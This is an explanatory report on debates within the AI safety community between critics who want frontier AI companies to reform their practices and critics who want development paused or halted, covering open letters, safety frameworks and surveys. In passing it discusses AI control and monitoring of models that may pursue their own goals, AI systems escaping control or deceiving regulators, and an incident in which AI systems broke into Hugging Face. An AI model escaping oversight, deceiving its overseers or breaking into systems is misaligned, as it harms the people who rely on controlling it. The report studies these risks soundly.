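# Reformist and abolitionist criticism of frontier AI companies within the AI safety community

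## The companies, their critics and the two kinds of criticism

Reformist critics want the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence to change how they build and release their systems, but do not ask them to stop. They call for more thorough testing and outside oversight, for instance. Abolitionist critics think no company should build such systems under present conditions, however careful it is. Both groups think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe as severe as human extinction, and many of their members have signed the same petitions.

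### The companies and the community around them

A frontier AI company trains general-purpose AI models (the programs behind products such as ChatGPT) at or near the most capable level. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic draw most of the criticism. Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI venture, are also frontier companies. Critics and staff often call these firms "labs", though some in the field now avoid the word because it makes large commercial businesses sound like research institutes.

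"The AI safety community" is a loose name for the people who work on preventing AI catastrophes. It includes academic researchers, nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, funders such as the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, campaign groups such as PauseAI, and the companies' own safety staff. For most of its history the community has preferred what Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes as an "inside game", in which members took jobs at the companies, in government or at think tanks and argued for caution from there.

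Outsiders often find the closeness between AI companies and their safety critics strange. In 2022 Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, imagined a "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and Greenpeace counted as two branches of one profession and went to the same parties. He wrote that AI safety worked like that, partly because people worried about AI had started the leading companies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. OpenAI's founders presented their venture as a way to keep AI from doing great harm. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers then left to found Anthropic as a more cautious alternative, and by Alexander's account most of its early $580 million in funding came from people who shared their worries.

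Alexander also gave reasons for not turning on the companies. A campaign to shame them would do the most damage to those that respond to shame, and so might give the lead to rivals who cared less about safety. The companies funded safety teams and gave them access to the newest models, and a hostile movement might lose both. Most AI researchers did not yet have strong views about safety, and an open fight could turn them against it. He thought the case for hostility "pretty slim". However, his argument depends on the careful company eventually using its lead for safety, and in 2022 no company had faced that choice. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US rejects the distinction between careful and careless companies. He told Transformer that some people in the community still see certain companies as "good guys", when all of them are running the same race.

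### The danger, and what a company can do about it

Both camps worry most about losing control of AI systems. In his *Written statement* to a group of US senators, Malo Bourgon (2023), MIRI's chief executive, traced this risk to how the systems are built. Developers design a learning procedure and run it on vast amounts of data, rather than designing the system part by part. The result is a network of numbers, trillions of them in the largest systems, that nobody can read. Developers can see the inputs and outputs, but they cannot yet check what the system is aiming at or make sure that it aims at what they intended. Researchers call the effort to make sure of this alignment.

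A chess program with the wrong goal is harmless, but Bourgon was concerned about systems that surpass people at science, persuasion and strategy as thoroughly as programs already surpass them at chess. People have wiped out many species without hating them, because human goals conflicted with what those species needed, and a more capable AI with its own goals could do the same to people. In 2023 Bourgon did not think existing systems posed this threat, but he thought systems in the near future might. He also thought extinction was the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI before anyone had solved alignment.

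Many people who accept this mechanism put the odds much lower. Alexander, writing the same year, guessed there was about a 20% chance that AI would destroy the world. That is still an enormous risk, but someone who holds this view can believe that better testing and more research would remove much of it. They can also weigh the risk against the benefits of AI, which someone who expects near-certain disaster cannot do.

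The companies' main response to the danger is to publish safety frameworks, policies that state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. For example, a company might test whether a new model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, and commit to stronger security and tighter limits on use if it could. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Bourgon told the senators that such voluntary commitments were not enough, because AI companies' soaring value gave them an almost irresistible reason to keep going even when their systems posed severe risks. He wanted the government to require safeguards by law.

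A pause would go further, but the best-known proposal covered only the training of models larger than the largest then available. Existing products would have stayed on the market and most AI research would have continued, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Regulators could set the limit by the amount of computation used in a training run, which most researchers treat as a fair proxy for how powerful the resulting model will be. Only a handful of developers could have trained a model above that limit.

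Proposals differ in who stops, when and for how long. In a unilateral pause, one company stops whether or not its rivals do. A conditional pause is a stop or slowdown that begins only when a stated condition is met, such as a dangerous test result or an agreement by rivals to stop too. A halt is an enforced stop to frontier development by all developers, with no fixed end date.

### The letter and the statement of 2023

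The present argument took shape around two short documents. One was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked all AI labs to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. It called for a public, verifiable pause that included every key actor, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, the companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would enforce. The letter therefore asked companies to stop in order to reform, which people with quite different aims could support.

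By 5 May the institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, had counted 27,565 signatures, and the total later passed 30,000. The signers included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, and Musk, who announced xAI a few months later. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, and three research scientists at DeepMind also signed. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky did not sign, and in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023) he granted that six months would be better than nothing but thought the letter was "asking for too little".

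No company paused. When the six months ran out that September, Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, complained in the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that the companies admitted they might need to slow down but would not say when or how. A year after the letter, he wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that if anything they had sped up. He acknowledged a burst of government activity that year, including a US executive order and a first international summit on AI safety. But he objected that even the companies that took safety seriously planned to keep experimenting until the danger was plain before considering a pause.

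The letter also had a practical weakness, because a six-month pause could have fallen between two large training runs without delaying either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time.

The second document made no specific demands. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, according to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The longer list that the center put online also included Yudkowsky and Soares, as well as Connor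 Leahy and Andrea Miotti, who have since campaigned against building superintelligence. Meta's leaders had not signed, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, proposed the one-sentence format because he wanted a text that a wide range of people could accept. It worked because the sentence didn't instruct anyone to do anything, so Altman and Yudkowsky could both sign it even though Yudkowsky was demanding that Altman stop building. Krueger later founded a nonprofit that calls for an immediate, indefinite international moratorium.

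According to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), the reaction to the letter also exposed an identity-based conflict between people concerned about the harms AI already does, such as discrimination, and people concerned about what more powerful systems might do. Reformists and abolitionists, as this report uses the terms, mostly belong to the second group.

People in the AI safety community soon found that they disagreed about what a pause was for. In autumn 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate on the question, which Scott Alexander summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. Nobody in the debate defended the plain six-month pause. Alexander called the letter proposing it a compromise that people had signed to show support for various stronger ideas. Some participants wanted companies to pause just before AI became dangerous, when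 researchers would have the most advanced models to study. Others wanted to stop until governments had set up a regulator, or to stop altogether, and some opposed any pause.

Opponents of a pause had two main arguments. The first was that computer chips would keep improving during a pause, so companies could make one sudden jump when it ended instead of several small steps, which are easier to study and correct. The second was that a pause would most disadvantage those who obeyed it, who would tend to be the more careful companies and countries. Both arguments are strongest against a short or patchy pause. Enforcement by all the major powers would address much of the second, but it is the hardest thing to get.

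David Manheim, who took part and favoured regulation, concluded that the participants differed mainly in their predictions and hardly at all in their values. People who expected alignment to go well opposed pausing, and he thought most of those who expected it to go badly were open to evidence that particular systems were safe. There was also a political disagreement. The essay *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* notes that people in the community usually dismiss a pause as politically impossible and prefer modest steps. It responds that modest steps can fail too, citing SB 1047, a fairly light California safety bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024.

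### One weak test, two complaints

Suppose a company is about to release a new model and wants to know whether it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The company's staff question the model for four days, get vague answers, and conclude that the risk is low. An outside researcher later shows that the same model gives much more useful help when it has better prompts and a few ordinary software tools.

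A reformist will say the test was bad and ask for a better one. They will want outside evaluators to have weeks with the model and the freedom to test it aggressively, and they will want the company to publish its methods and state in advance which result would block a release. The company could do each of these things before its next model, and an outsider could check whether it had.

An abolitionist will ask why the company built the model at all, when it had to rely on four days of questions to learn what it had made. A longer test would find more, but a test can only show what the testers manage to draw out of a system. It cannot show that the developers understand the system or could control a much more capable successor, which the company is probably already planning. On this view, a better test may even do harm by making the next model look safe to build.

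Reformists and abolitionists can agree on the facts. Reformists assume that the company will build the next model anyway and try to make doing so less dangerous, while abolitionists refuse to make that assumption.

In July 2026, shortly after OpenAI's systems had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, 1,224 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. By one count based on LinkedIn headcounts, the signers made up nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff, about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

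The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, called the employees' letter the most important open letter in years. He would have liked blunter language about extinction, but thought the vagueness was needed to get so many signatures. Soares, whose reply Mowshowitz reprinted, called the wording "softpedaling". He argued that if experts disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of killing everyone, the authorities would close it at once, and its engineers would not open a joint statement by praising better commutes. Both men welcomed the signers' admission that society may need to buy time.

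### Where the two words come from

The terms come from older campaigns. The British and American movements against slavery made "abolitionist" a familiar word, and Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, has looked to the British one for encouragement. He told Transformer that slavery, too, was deeply embedded in the economy and very costly to end. But people who expect dangerous AI within a few years believe they have less time than the British campaign took. Its members formed their committee against the slave trade in 1787 and won a ban on the trade in 1807, and slavery itself lasted about three decades more.

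Animal advocacy is a closer parallel. Gary Francione, an American law professor, argued in *Rain Without Thunder* (1996) that campaigns for kinder treatment of farm animals differ fundamentally from the demand that people stop using animals. He called his opponents "welfarist" and came to see their campaigns as counterproductive because they reassure the public. The terms "reform" and "abolition" are more often paired in arguments about prisons, where abolitionists such as Angela Davis fault reformers for taking the prison itself for granted. Some prison abolitionists support reforms that shrink the system without making it more respectable.

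Critics of AI companies also combine reformist and abolitionist positions. In the same 2023 statement, Bourgon asked Congress to require tests for dangerous capabilities, which any reformist could endorse, and to lead a coalition of countries that would agree not to build smarter-than-human AI. He also wanted a registry of advanced chips, which would help a regulator supervise the companies and would be needed to enforce a halt. The terms "reformist" and "abolitionist" therefore describe particular criticisms better than they describe people.

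Few people in this debate call themselves abolitionists. They say "pause", "stop" or "shut it down", and public appeals for restraint have often avoided even the word "ban". One signer of the 2025 superintelligence statement avoided it in The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*. The label also implies a stronger position than most of them hold. Francione would object to using animals even if every farm were humane, whereas Bourgon's coalition would hold back only until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe to go ahead, which Bourgon thought might take generations of research.

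## The range of positions from reforming companies to halting development

The choice between reform and a halt combines five questions: what a critic demands, of whom, on what condition, for how long, and by what means. People can agree on most of the answers and still disagree on one. For example, a company's safety framework and Bourgon's coalition of countries could both lead to a stop, but the framework would stop only that company, and only after a bad test result.

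### Five questions in one

Demands to slow or pause AI development are easy to misread. In June 2026 Anthropic published a blog post on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and news outlets reported that the company was urging a global pause. It had only asked for the option, as the campaign group ControlAI objected in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* (2026). That September Anthropic's chief executive did ask for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, but that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

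In a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, used a car to explain the difference between pausing and pacing AI development. He compared pausing to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not adding a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 mph to 10,000 mph, at least until someone can turn the engine off.

Positions also differ on who has to stop. In 2025 about 30 readers of LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety community argues, voted on a long list of policies in *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*. The most popular was an immediate worldwide pause, while support for one country pausing alone was near zero. The respondents were a small group of volunteers, but their answers are consistent, because a country that paused alone might give up its lead without making anyone safer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma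 as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Leo Gao, a technical staff member at OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down". Because Gao was asking for an agreement, he could hold this view and keep working at OpenAI.

A proposed stop can have conditions for when it begins or when it ends. In the 2023 pause debate, some participants wanted what Scott Alexander called a "surgical pause", beginning just before AI became dangerous. He pointed out in Astral Codex Ten that people might not recognise that moment. Amodei's case for slowing down in 2026 also depends on timing. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, and compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting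 on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

One reader of ControlAI's post explained why people choose different conditions for a pause. Someone who expects AI to go well if developers take sensible precautions will see the option of a future pause as one of those precautions, and an immediate pause as a huge loss. Someone who expects disaster may fear that by the time the warning signs are clear, a pause will no longer work.

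Proposed stops range in length from months to forever. Alexander reasoned that if China were two years behind the West, a surgical pause could last just under two years. Amodei similarly wrote in 2026 that democracies could slow down only as far as their lead over authoritarian countries allowed. Rob Bensinger of MIRI defended a total stop, which Alexander thought might delay advanced AI by a few decades. Alexander argued that hostile countries could keep working, training methods would become more efficient, and chips would improve, until eventually people could train an advanced model on a laptop. Governments would then have to restrict ordinary computers or give up. Matthew Barnett, another participant, worried that a stop might never end, and gave examples of supposedly temporary bans that became permanent, such as the ban on testing nuclear weapons above ground.

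Critics also choose between persuasion, law, treaty and protest, and the choice affects how much of what they demand they can get. Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for a US law that would force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). ControlAI wants a coalition of countries that would prevent superintelligence abroad as well as at home. Others have protested. Holly Elmore, for example, led demonstrations at Meta's San Francisco office in 2023.

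Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, thought that training models even slightly larger than the best of the day added noticeably to the risk. But he feared that campaigning for a full pause would produce a worse, partial one that covered only some countries, or that stopped large training runs while companies kept buying chips and refining their methods. When such a pause ended, progress might be extraordinarily fast. He also supported responsible scaling policies.

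### Six positions

The table below sets out six common combinations of answers. The Future of Life Institute represents outside pressure because it publishes a scorecard that grades companies on safety. David Manheim represents binding law. In a comment under Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), he said he wanted governments to immediately monitor large-scale computing, make clear that existing laws apply to AI, and commit to building an international system of regulation. He insisted that none of these steps was a pause. Stop AI, a protest group, represents the permanent ban. *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, a 2025 survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the group's name as the label for the option "Never build AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

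| Position | What it demands | Of whom | On what condition | For how long | By what means | A holder, and a source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a company from inside | Outside evaluators with the same access as staff | One company first, then its rivals | None | Indefinitely | The company's own decisions and example | Dario Amodei, in Amodei |
| Outside pressure for better practice | Better testing, disclosure and governance | All frontier companies | None | Indefinitely | Published grades and persuasion | Future of Life Institute |
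| Binding safety law | Monitoring of computing power and checks on new frontier models | Governments, and through them all companies | Each new model must pass | Indefinitely | National law, then international rules | David Manheim, in Astral Codex Ten |
| Conditional pause | A stop to training more capable models | The leading company, and preferably its rivals too | Signs that dangerous AI is near | Up to the length of the lead over rivals | Company promises, agreements or law | An anonymous researcher at a major AI company, in Astral Codex Ten |
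| International halt | A stop to frontier development | All governments | Begins now | Possibly decades | Treaty, with controls on chips | Rob Bensinger, in Astral Codex Ten |
| Permanent ban | Nobody ever builds AGI | Everyone | None | Forever | Protest and law | Stop AI, in *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* |

Neighbouring rows overlap. If a company promises to stop training when a model fails a test, and means it, its safety framework is a conditional pause for one company. Amodei belongs partly in the fourth row as well as the first, because Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators on its own, but he made a common limit on the pace of progress depend on coordination between companies, with government help.

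A binding law can also amount to a halt if nobody can pass the test. Alexander concluded from how American regulators had treated nuclear power, medicines and housing that a similar regulator for AI might slow progress by orders of magnitude or stop it. He called this prospect depressing, but suggested that people who feared AI would destroy the world should perhaps accept it. But he warned that such a regulator could be worse than a total stop if an AI system learned to deceive it or could cause a disaster during testing. The choice between strict regulation and a halt therefore depends a lot on whether regulators could trust the tests.

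People who hold the last two positions often campaign together, but they want different futures. Most participants in the 2023 debate agreed that any pause would be temporary, and supporters of a halt generally hope to build advanced AI safely one day. Alexander thought giving it up for good would be dangerous. He guessed that without AI, humanity had at least a 50% chance of being dead or in steep decline within a century, most likely because of engineered diseases. LessWrong voters moderately supported shutting AI down for decades but strongly opposed never building AGI.

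### Tegmark's two camps

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, thinks one division matters more than all of these. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Tegmark (2025) wrote that people who identify with AI safety had increasingly split into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think superintelligence is inevitable because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so their own company or country should build it first. Camp B says "don't race to superintelligence", because the race could end in tyranny, in people losing control of their future, or in extinction.

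Tegmark used a petition, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, to distinguish the camps. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would stay in force until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. An introduction above the text welcomes AI tools that could improve health and prosperity.

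The institute released the statement on 22 October 2025, with signers who included scientists, celebrities and religious leaders (Nolan 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* said the signers were the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety and included five Nobel laureates. The statement soon had more than 50,000 signatures, and the total later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a matching petition by the campaign group Ekō.

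Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023. Tegmark reports that he offered the new statement to the chief executive of every US frontier AI company and that none of them signed. In his view, the 2023 statement let people who wanted to build superintelligence and people who wanted to prevent it appear to be on the same side, and he meant the new one to show the public that they weren't.

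One reader defended the division more strongly, arguing that people who want to prevent superintelligence, at least for now, and people who want to build it carefully are attempting very different things with very different results, and that politeness should not hide this. This is a good argument about decisions, because a company about to train a system that might be superintelligent can only go ahead or not. But the division also needs to describe what people believe, and it does that less well.

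### How well the camps fit

Company leaders mostly hold the position Tegmark assigns them, at least in the United States. In China, Peng Zhang, the chief executive of the AI company Z.ai, signed the statement, according to the Future of Life Institute's scorecard. The institute also counted six current staff at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI who had signed. These companies employ thousands of people, and more than a thousand frontier company employees signed the much milder *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) letter, so support for a prohibition inside the companies looks small. It may be larger than the signatures suggest, since Tegmark wrote that someone at a leading company had told him they would sign if they did not fear for their career.

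Declining to sign doesn't show that someone wants to race, either. An OpenAI employee replied to Tegmark that colleagues should feel free to sign, and believed they would not suffer for it. But the employee thought the text was too vague to become good law, because there is no agreed definition of superintelligence or of what separates working on it from working on AI in general. The employee also thought a prohibition might drive development into secrecy, which would be terrible for safety. Another reader, who had signed the 2023 statement, liked the demand for scientific consensus but would not sign because of the demand for public support. This reader thought elites had often been right to defend unpopular policies, such as free speech and immigration.

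Tegmark had partly anticipated the complaint about vagueness. He wrote that experts and legislators settle the wording of a law after the public has agreed that it wants one, as they did with laws against child pornography. Many laws do come about this way, but that doesn't help much with the OpenAI employee's practical difficulty, because a company that trains a general-purpose model can always say that it is only building a better product. Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away could sign the statement without asking the companies to change their current work, while someone who expects it within a few years would be asking them to stop almost at once.

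Tegmark also wrote that Camp A tends to prefer self-regulation and voluntary commitments, while Camp B tends to prefer binding standards like those of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which stops companies in the US from selling medicines until independent experts have approved them. But many reformists want binding standards too. Manheim proposed an agency like the FDA in 2023 and insisted that he was not asking for a pause. Even Amodei, whose company Tegmark's critics would put at the centre of Camp A, called on governments to make other frontier companies accept embedded outside evaluators. Tegmark could answer that this is much weaker than requiring permission to sell a product, and that Amodei proposed it almost a year after the two camps were named.

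The comparison to medicines has another problem. The FDA lets a company invent a drug and study it in the laboratory, and steps in mainly when the company wants to test it on people or sell it. Many supporters of a halt fear what an AI system could do before its release, so they would consider a rule about sales too late. One reader told Tegmark to use the International Atomic Energy Agency as the model instead. Its inspectors visit nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons, whether or not anything is for sale.

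The survey that mentioned Stop AI gives some idea of how opinion ranges between the camps. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members work on AI safety. Because people had accused the movement both of wanting to speed AI up and of wanting to stop it, the survey asked forum users to place themselves on a 21-point scale, from subsidising superintelligence everywhere without regulation to never building AGI.

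Of the 39 people who voted, 13% wanted AGI never to be built, 26% wanted some form of pause immediately, and 21% wanted a pause triggered by a particular event or threshold. Another 31% preferred other regulation, 5% were neutral, and 5% wanted to speed up AI in a safer US company. About half the voters therefore wanted either a conditional pause or regulation without a pause. It is unclear where they belong in Tegmark's division, and only some of them would sign the 2025 statement.

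A second question, about personal conduct, drew 27 votes. Between 67% and 74% of voters thought it acceptable to work at a frontier AI company in some role, and about half of that group accepted work on making the models more capable. Roughly 60% of voters on the first question wanted a pause or a ban, now or later, so some people probably supported a pause or ban while accepting work at these companies. The poll's author warned that the sample was tiny and possibly unrepresentative, and that some people may have averaged several opinions into one point on the scale. The poll also didn't measure the views of the movement's largest donors, whose money has more influence on AI safety than 39 forum users do.

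### A halt as the goal and reform as the next step

A person can reasonably hold both views. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, an alignment researcher's reply to Tegmark, divides the positions differently. Plan 1 is to get countries to stop the race to superintelligence, so that people can build it safely later. Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go as well as possible if the race continues. The researcher, who was moving from technical work to Plan 1, pointed out that the plans are not opposed. A person can think a treaty would be much safer, doubt that it will happen, and spend their career on testing and oversight in case it doesn't.

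Others in the discussion held versions of the same view. One reader complained that Tegmark had overlooked people who want ambitious global coordination, also want to invest in safety in case coordination fails, and think that a relatively responsible company should not stop alone. Another supported Camp B but expected it to lose, so was working on alignment in the hope that Camp A would not kill everyone. The philosopher William MacAskill put the chance of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%. He called for an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, according to *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and did not strongly object to slowing AI down as one measure among many.

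People who agree on all this can still disagree about how hard the technical problem is. One participant in the *Plan 1 and Plan 2* discussion, who was working mostly on international coordination, set out why sincere people are not persuaded that a halt is necessary. Some think developers can build AI that accepts correction, as long as they do not push its abilities too far. Some doubt that AI will suddenly leap ahead of human control. Others think a long pause would become politically unstable or need a suffocating bureaucracy. Some expect governments to act only after a frightening demonstration, so somebody has to build the system that provides it. The participant leaned towards the pessimists but was at most 75% confident on any of the technical points.

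Critics can also disagree about funding and about speaking publicly. According to *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, which gave no figures, far more funding went to Plan 2, so an extra dollar would do more good on Plan 1 even for someone who thought a treaty unlikely. Many people who privately favoured an international stop also seemed reluctant to support one publicly. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* attributed this partly to their working alongside people whose real motive was status and who had talked themselves into believing that they must build superintelligence first.

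The hardest disagreement is over whether the two plans interfere with each other. A critic of the post replied that they do, because people who aren't trying to stop the race, and who think their own side is more careful, will want their side to go faster. This objection doesn't apply to every kind of reform. An outside evaluator who finds a flaw in Anthropic's tests does not make a treaty harder to reach. But founding a new frontier company to build AI more carefully adds a rival for the other companies to outrun and a developer that any future treaty would have to restrain.

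## The case for criticism that aims to improve company practice

Reformists think better testing would make frontier AI less dangerous, though few think it would make it safe. They think critics can persuade companies to do this testing, and that a careful company might make things worse if it stopped development on its own.

### Safety measures for a company in a hurry

Reformists assume that companies will build the next frontier systems anyway. If so, a measure that makes those systems a little safer is worth winning, even if it falls far short of what the danger requires.

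Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they have harmful goals. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), he described several levels of caution that a developer might adopt. At the most careful level, a developer would want less than a 1% chance that its AI systems escape its control in their first year of use. He thought competition would probably rule this out, and that even fairly reasonable developers would be in a huge rush. His essay is mainly about a developer that is both rushed and unreasonable. This developer pays lip service to the risks of AI, but only ten of its employees take seriously the danger that its systems will pursue goals of their own.

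Shlegeris imagined giving the ten about 3% of the company's computing power, and wrote that having ten such people is much better than having none. They have little political capital and can stay only while the company finds it easier to put up with them than to fire them. Their safety measures have to use few resources and stay out of everyone else's way, because colleagues will undo anything that slows them down. He favours AI control techniques, which try to stop a model doing serious harm even if it is trying to. One team can handle much of the complexity of these techniques itself, for example by monitoring how the company uses its own models. The ten could also collect evidence of danger that might change their colleagues' minds. People outside the company could help by developing methods that a rushed company could adopt with little effort.

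His collaborator Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorted plans by how much political will they need. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation, which gives about ten years for safety work. In Plan B the US government secures one to three years, and in Plan C a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. Plan D is close to Shlegeris's scenario, with a small internal team and limited computing power. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* (2026) sets out what a responsible company should concentrate on under Plan C.

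Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, gives a more general reason for asking for measures that put little burden on companies. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) he wrote that critics should seek the most risk reduction they can get "per unit of business pain". He doesn't value business goals for their own sake, but he expects that if a measure burdens a company heavily and does little for safety, staff will follow its letter, ignore its purpose, and resent safety work in general.

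Some of Shlegeris's readers doubted that many measures would meet his conditions. One, drawing partly on experience at Google, thought that "approximately zero" useful measures make nobody's work harder, since even asking another team for information takes up that team's time. This reader also expected the ten to get nearer 0.3% of the computing power than 3%, but thought they could still do useful work with it. The same reader thought it was probably feasible to check records of the company's own AI use after the fact. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI had promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had at the time, spread over four years, and then backed out. A rushed company would therefore probably accept some measures, though perhaps only a few.

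Abolitionists reject the assumption that companies will build the systems anyway. They think governments and the public will demand less if everyone who is worried plans for the companies to go ahead. The assumption also looks weaker than it did when Shlegeris wrote. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026) describes a pause or slowdown as "pretty likely" after a string of incidents, above all the Hugging Face break-in. Its author had supported a pause but became warier of one after discussing it with another researcher.

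Even if the systems will be built, measures that companies can easily adopt may not help much. Many abolitionists think the chance of surviving superintelligence will stay near zero until safety work is vastly better than anything now planned. If they are right, a slightly better monitoring system would barely improve the odds. Karnofsky disagrees and thinks incremental improvements reduce the risk incrementally. This disagreement matters more to the argument than the size of anyone's computing budget. Monitoring that catches a clumsy model today could prevent real harm, but it is much less clear that monitoring would contain a system that understood it better than its designers did.

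### Requests that outsiders can check

Outsiders can check whether a company has met a specific request, such as giving evaluators more time. A company can easily agree to "take safety seriously", but nobody can tell whether it has kept its word. Specific requests also make it clearer to staff what they have to do, and legislators can copy them into law.

Karnofsky saw this happen from inside Anthropic. He helped to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies with METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, partly because he expected companies to try to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they had publicly linked to safety. Anthropic's policy called for strong protection against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. This took work from teams with different managers and priorities. Engineers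 had to build filters into the company's products and keep them cheap to run, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partners who sold access to the models had to run the same filters. Karnofsky thinks that without something like the policy, too many of these people would have put other work first. He is unsure whether the result justified the effort.

Specific standards also let outsiders evaluate companies rather than merely criticise them. Zach Stein-Perlman, who researches AI companies' safety practices, does this on his site AI Lab Watch. His *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* describes a table that readers can open up to see what lies behind each grade. He wasn't happy with the numbers and mostly regarded the scorecard as a collection of information. One reader asked what a score of 37% meant and wanted him to drop the percentages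 because they rested on guesswork. The complaint is reasonable, but the table is useful without the percentages. An evaluator has to say what good practice would be and give credit to a company that follows it. If a critic condemns every company equally, no company can improve its standing with that critic by testing its models better.

Abolitionists reply that a company can rewrite its promises. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped many of its commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky, who led the revision, answered that the policy had always allowed for changes, and that METR's original outline let a company continue if rivals rushed ahead. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible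 Scaling Policy v3*, a reader quoted an early description in which companies would delay development if their protections were not ready. The reader thought it would be odd if this had meant delaying only if others did.

Specific commitments can also give a company a reason not to examine its models' dangers too closely. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) explains that under the old policy, finding that a model had reached a higher danger level would have triggered very burdensome protections or even a pause. Anthropic therefore had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached that level. Outsiders can check whether a company has installed the filters it promised, but it is much harder for them to check whether the company was right that a model did not need stronger ones.

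These problems count against voluntary promises more than against specific requests. Mowshowitz could say exactly what Anthropic had dropped because the company had written it down, and a government could have fined a company for breaking the same rule if it had been law. Abolitionists can be specific too, since a ban on training runs above a set amount of computation is easier to describe than a good test for dangerous behaviour. Reformists have an advantage here only because a single company can meet their requests next month without waiting for a government to act.

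### What critics learn from company staff

Shlegeris thinks that arguing with company staff also makes critics less likely to fool themselves. *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025) contrasts "radicals", who want costly restrictions on AI development, with "moderates" like himself, who look for cheap measures and try to get companies to spend slightly more on safety. His audience is mostly company employees who understand AI and know how their employer works. They notice when he bluffs or when part of an argument is weak, and he then has to find better evidence or give the argument up. He also makes specific requests, so he can see whether people act on them.

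Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know less about AI and have little time for details. Shlegeris thinks this rewards campaigners for getting attention and sounding certain. Many of them seem sloppy to him and too ready to repeat slogans. He adds that none of this proves the moderates' strategy right, and that working inside a company carries its own substantial risks to a person's judgement.

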